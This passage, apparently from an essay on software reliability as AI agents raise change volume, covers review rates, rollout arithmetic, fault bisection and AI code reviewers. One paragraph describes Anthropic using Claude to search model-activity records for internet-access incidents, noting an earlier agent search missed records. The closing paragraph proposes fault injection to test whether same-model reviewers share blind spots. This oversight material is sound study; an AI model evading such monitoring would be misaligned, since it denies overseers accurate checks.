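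Changes by people who run many agents at once may get even less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on GitHub and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. For operators of agent fleets, the rate was below 30%, though the same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024.

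More frequent changes also make bake time harder to maintain. The table compares ten changes a day with 31 for a team that releases one version at a time, each over five working days. It assumes one change in 100 is faulty.

| | 10 changes a day | 31 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in each version | 50 | 155 |
| Chance that at least one is faulty | 39% | 79% |
| Tests needed to find one faulty change by repeated halving | 6 | 8 |
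| Pairs of changes that might conflict | 1,225 | 11,935 |

At the higher rate, four out of five versions contain a fault, and rolling one back can delay more than 150 good changes. To return to 50 changes per version, the team would have to finish each rollout in about a day and a half, which would miss faults that take longer to appear. It could instead run several rollouts at once, but then, like Azure, it would have to work out which one caused a fault.

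Finding the faulty change by repeatedly halving the list of suspect changes takes only two more tests, but if the fault takes six hours to appear, those tests add 12 hours. Halving also works poorly when two changes are harmless alone but cause a fault together, and there are almost ten times as many pairs to consider. Each change also takes longer to read, because the median pull request in He and colleagues' study grew from 35 lines to 61.

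### Agents as reviewers and investigators

Agents may also strengthen these defenses. At the same company, automated AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%, while the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But their measures don't cover outages or slow damage to the code, and people may have given AI the safer changes. The study therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers catch what human reviewers would have caught.

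There is some evidence for other uses of AI. In Meta's trial, a machine-learning model recommended looser health-check thresholds, and the checks missed no more faults than before. Anthropic used Claude to investigate its own incidents. Filtering 481 million records of model activity for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, left 9.2 million for Claude to review. At a minute per record, this review would have taken one person more than 75 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. An earlier search by an agent had missed a set of relevant records, including the fourth incident, so agents' investigations need checking as well.

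In Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast*, Hochstein writes that he does not expect AI to improve reliability, because language models are poorly suited to preventing systems from running out of capacity and are more likely to add to the load. GitHub's August outage supports his point about load, and no code reviewer could have prevented it. But GitHub is now reviewing its lower-priority processor and memory alerts to find components that might fail in a sudden surge, and an agent could plausibly do that continuously.

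An agent that reviews code written by the same model may miss the same faults that the model missed when writing it. A company could measure this by adding known faults to a sample of changes in a test environment and counting how many its human and AI reviewers each catch. It could then have people review the kinds of change where the AI reviewers miss the most faults.
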